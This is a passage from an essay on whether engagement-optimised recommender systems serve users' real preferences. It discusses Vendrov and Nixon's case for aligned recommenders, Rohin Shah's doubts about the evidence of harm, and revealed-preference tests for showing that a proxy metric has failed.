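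The engineer answered that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and that few rate anything. The engineer also asked what Netflix should conclude about people's true preferences if recommending the documentaries made more of them cancel. Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, the engineer added, so in theory its interests conflict with its customers' only if people spend money on things they don't want. This is a reasonable defence of a paid service, but it doesn't extend to free ones. It also sets a low standard, because people will keep paying for a service that is worth its price even if its recommendations could be much better.

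### Vendrov and Nixon's case, and Shah's doubts

In a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that popular recommenders optimise metrics that are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". An aligned recommender would aim for what users would want with more information and time to think. For instance, it might send them a monthly summary of how they had spent their time and let them set the mix they prefer.

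They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million years of human life each year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1 per cent, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The hours come from company figures, but the 1 per cent is an assumption, and Vendrov expressed very low confidence that the essay's numbers meant anything. They thought their strongest argument was that the work would also help to align more advanced AI, since both tasks involve learning what people value from limited feedback.

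The essay originally presented addiction, damaged relationships, weaker thinking and political radicalisation as results of recommenders. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went through the four sources given for these claims. Two were news articles, which he didn't trust. The third described what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and he saw no connection to damaged relationships. The fourth linked phones to reduced cognitive capacity, which he thought email could explain just as well. He was "pretty unconvinced that there even is a major problem", though not convinced that there wasn't one. He argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a given change would help or hurt.

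One of the essay's authors agreed that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", and they added a note saying so in October 2021. But the author still argued that some changes would probably be good whether or not recommenders were doing harm. These included optimising for people's considered judgement of what they had seen, letting users say what they want in ordinary language, and opening the systems to researchers.

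Shah replied that each could go wrong. A company might collect too few considered judgements, so that its model recommended terrible things the judgements didn't cover. The judgements might come from unrepresentative people and spoil the service for those who want mindless fun. People might also misjudge themselves, remove everything frivolous and then stop using the service. If users could ask for content in plain language, they might request proof that their political opponents are awful. If outsiders found biases in a recommender, the company might have to scrap it, leaving everyone worse off. Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than a company's own staff unless the company's incentives conflicted with users' interests.

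Facebook's internal documents describe such a conflict of incentives. The worry about fun is also realistic, since people enjoyed recommendations less when they were based on their ideals. Shah's caution about the size of the harm has held up fairly well, because neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues detected a change in well-being when they altered people's feeds.

### Showing failure without a theory of welfare

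Two feeds are enough to show that a proxy has failed, if there is good reason to think the one with the higher score is worse. Like Neth's test for harm, this does not require a complete theory of welfare.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel offer a cautious way to make such comparisons. They count one option as better than another, roughly, if people never choose the second when the first is available. Suppose Ana clicks on spam when her feed contains nothing else, but never when it also contains a post from a friend. A recommender that fills her feed with spam may get plenty of clicks, but by this test she would be better off with the friend's posts. The test doesn't overrule any of her choices, but it can't rank the two genres for the Netflix viewer who picks documentaries on some evenings and crime shows on others.

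A proxy can also fail by the standard of the people who chose it. Facebook's users eventually became less active without the quality safeguards, so short-term activity was a bad guide even to the company's commercial interests. When users have a known purpose, such as finding a job on LinkedIn, showing that the proxy works against that purpose is enough to show that it fails.

Other cases require some trust in what people say. The Knight-Georgetown Institute quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Few accounts of welfare imply that the clicks are a better measure than the stated dislike, though someone might value a post about a massacre without liking it.

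None of these tests measures the size of a loss, so they can't show whether recommenders are a major problem or justify Vendrov and Nixon's figure of a million years. They also don't determine what to maximise instead. To choose between the documentaries and the crime shows, a designer has to decide whether enjoyment or considered judgement matters more. PEAR's 54 per cent gain also assumes that Fay's utility can be added to other people's on a common scale. A designer who doubts that such sums mean anything could still decide to run the trial, because in the model it lowers each other user's utility by less than 0.3 per cent when the next visit has a weight of 0.99.
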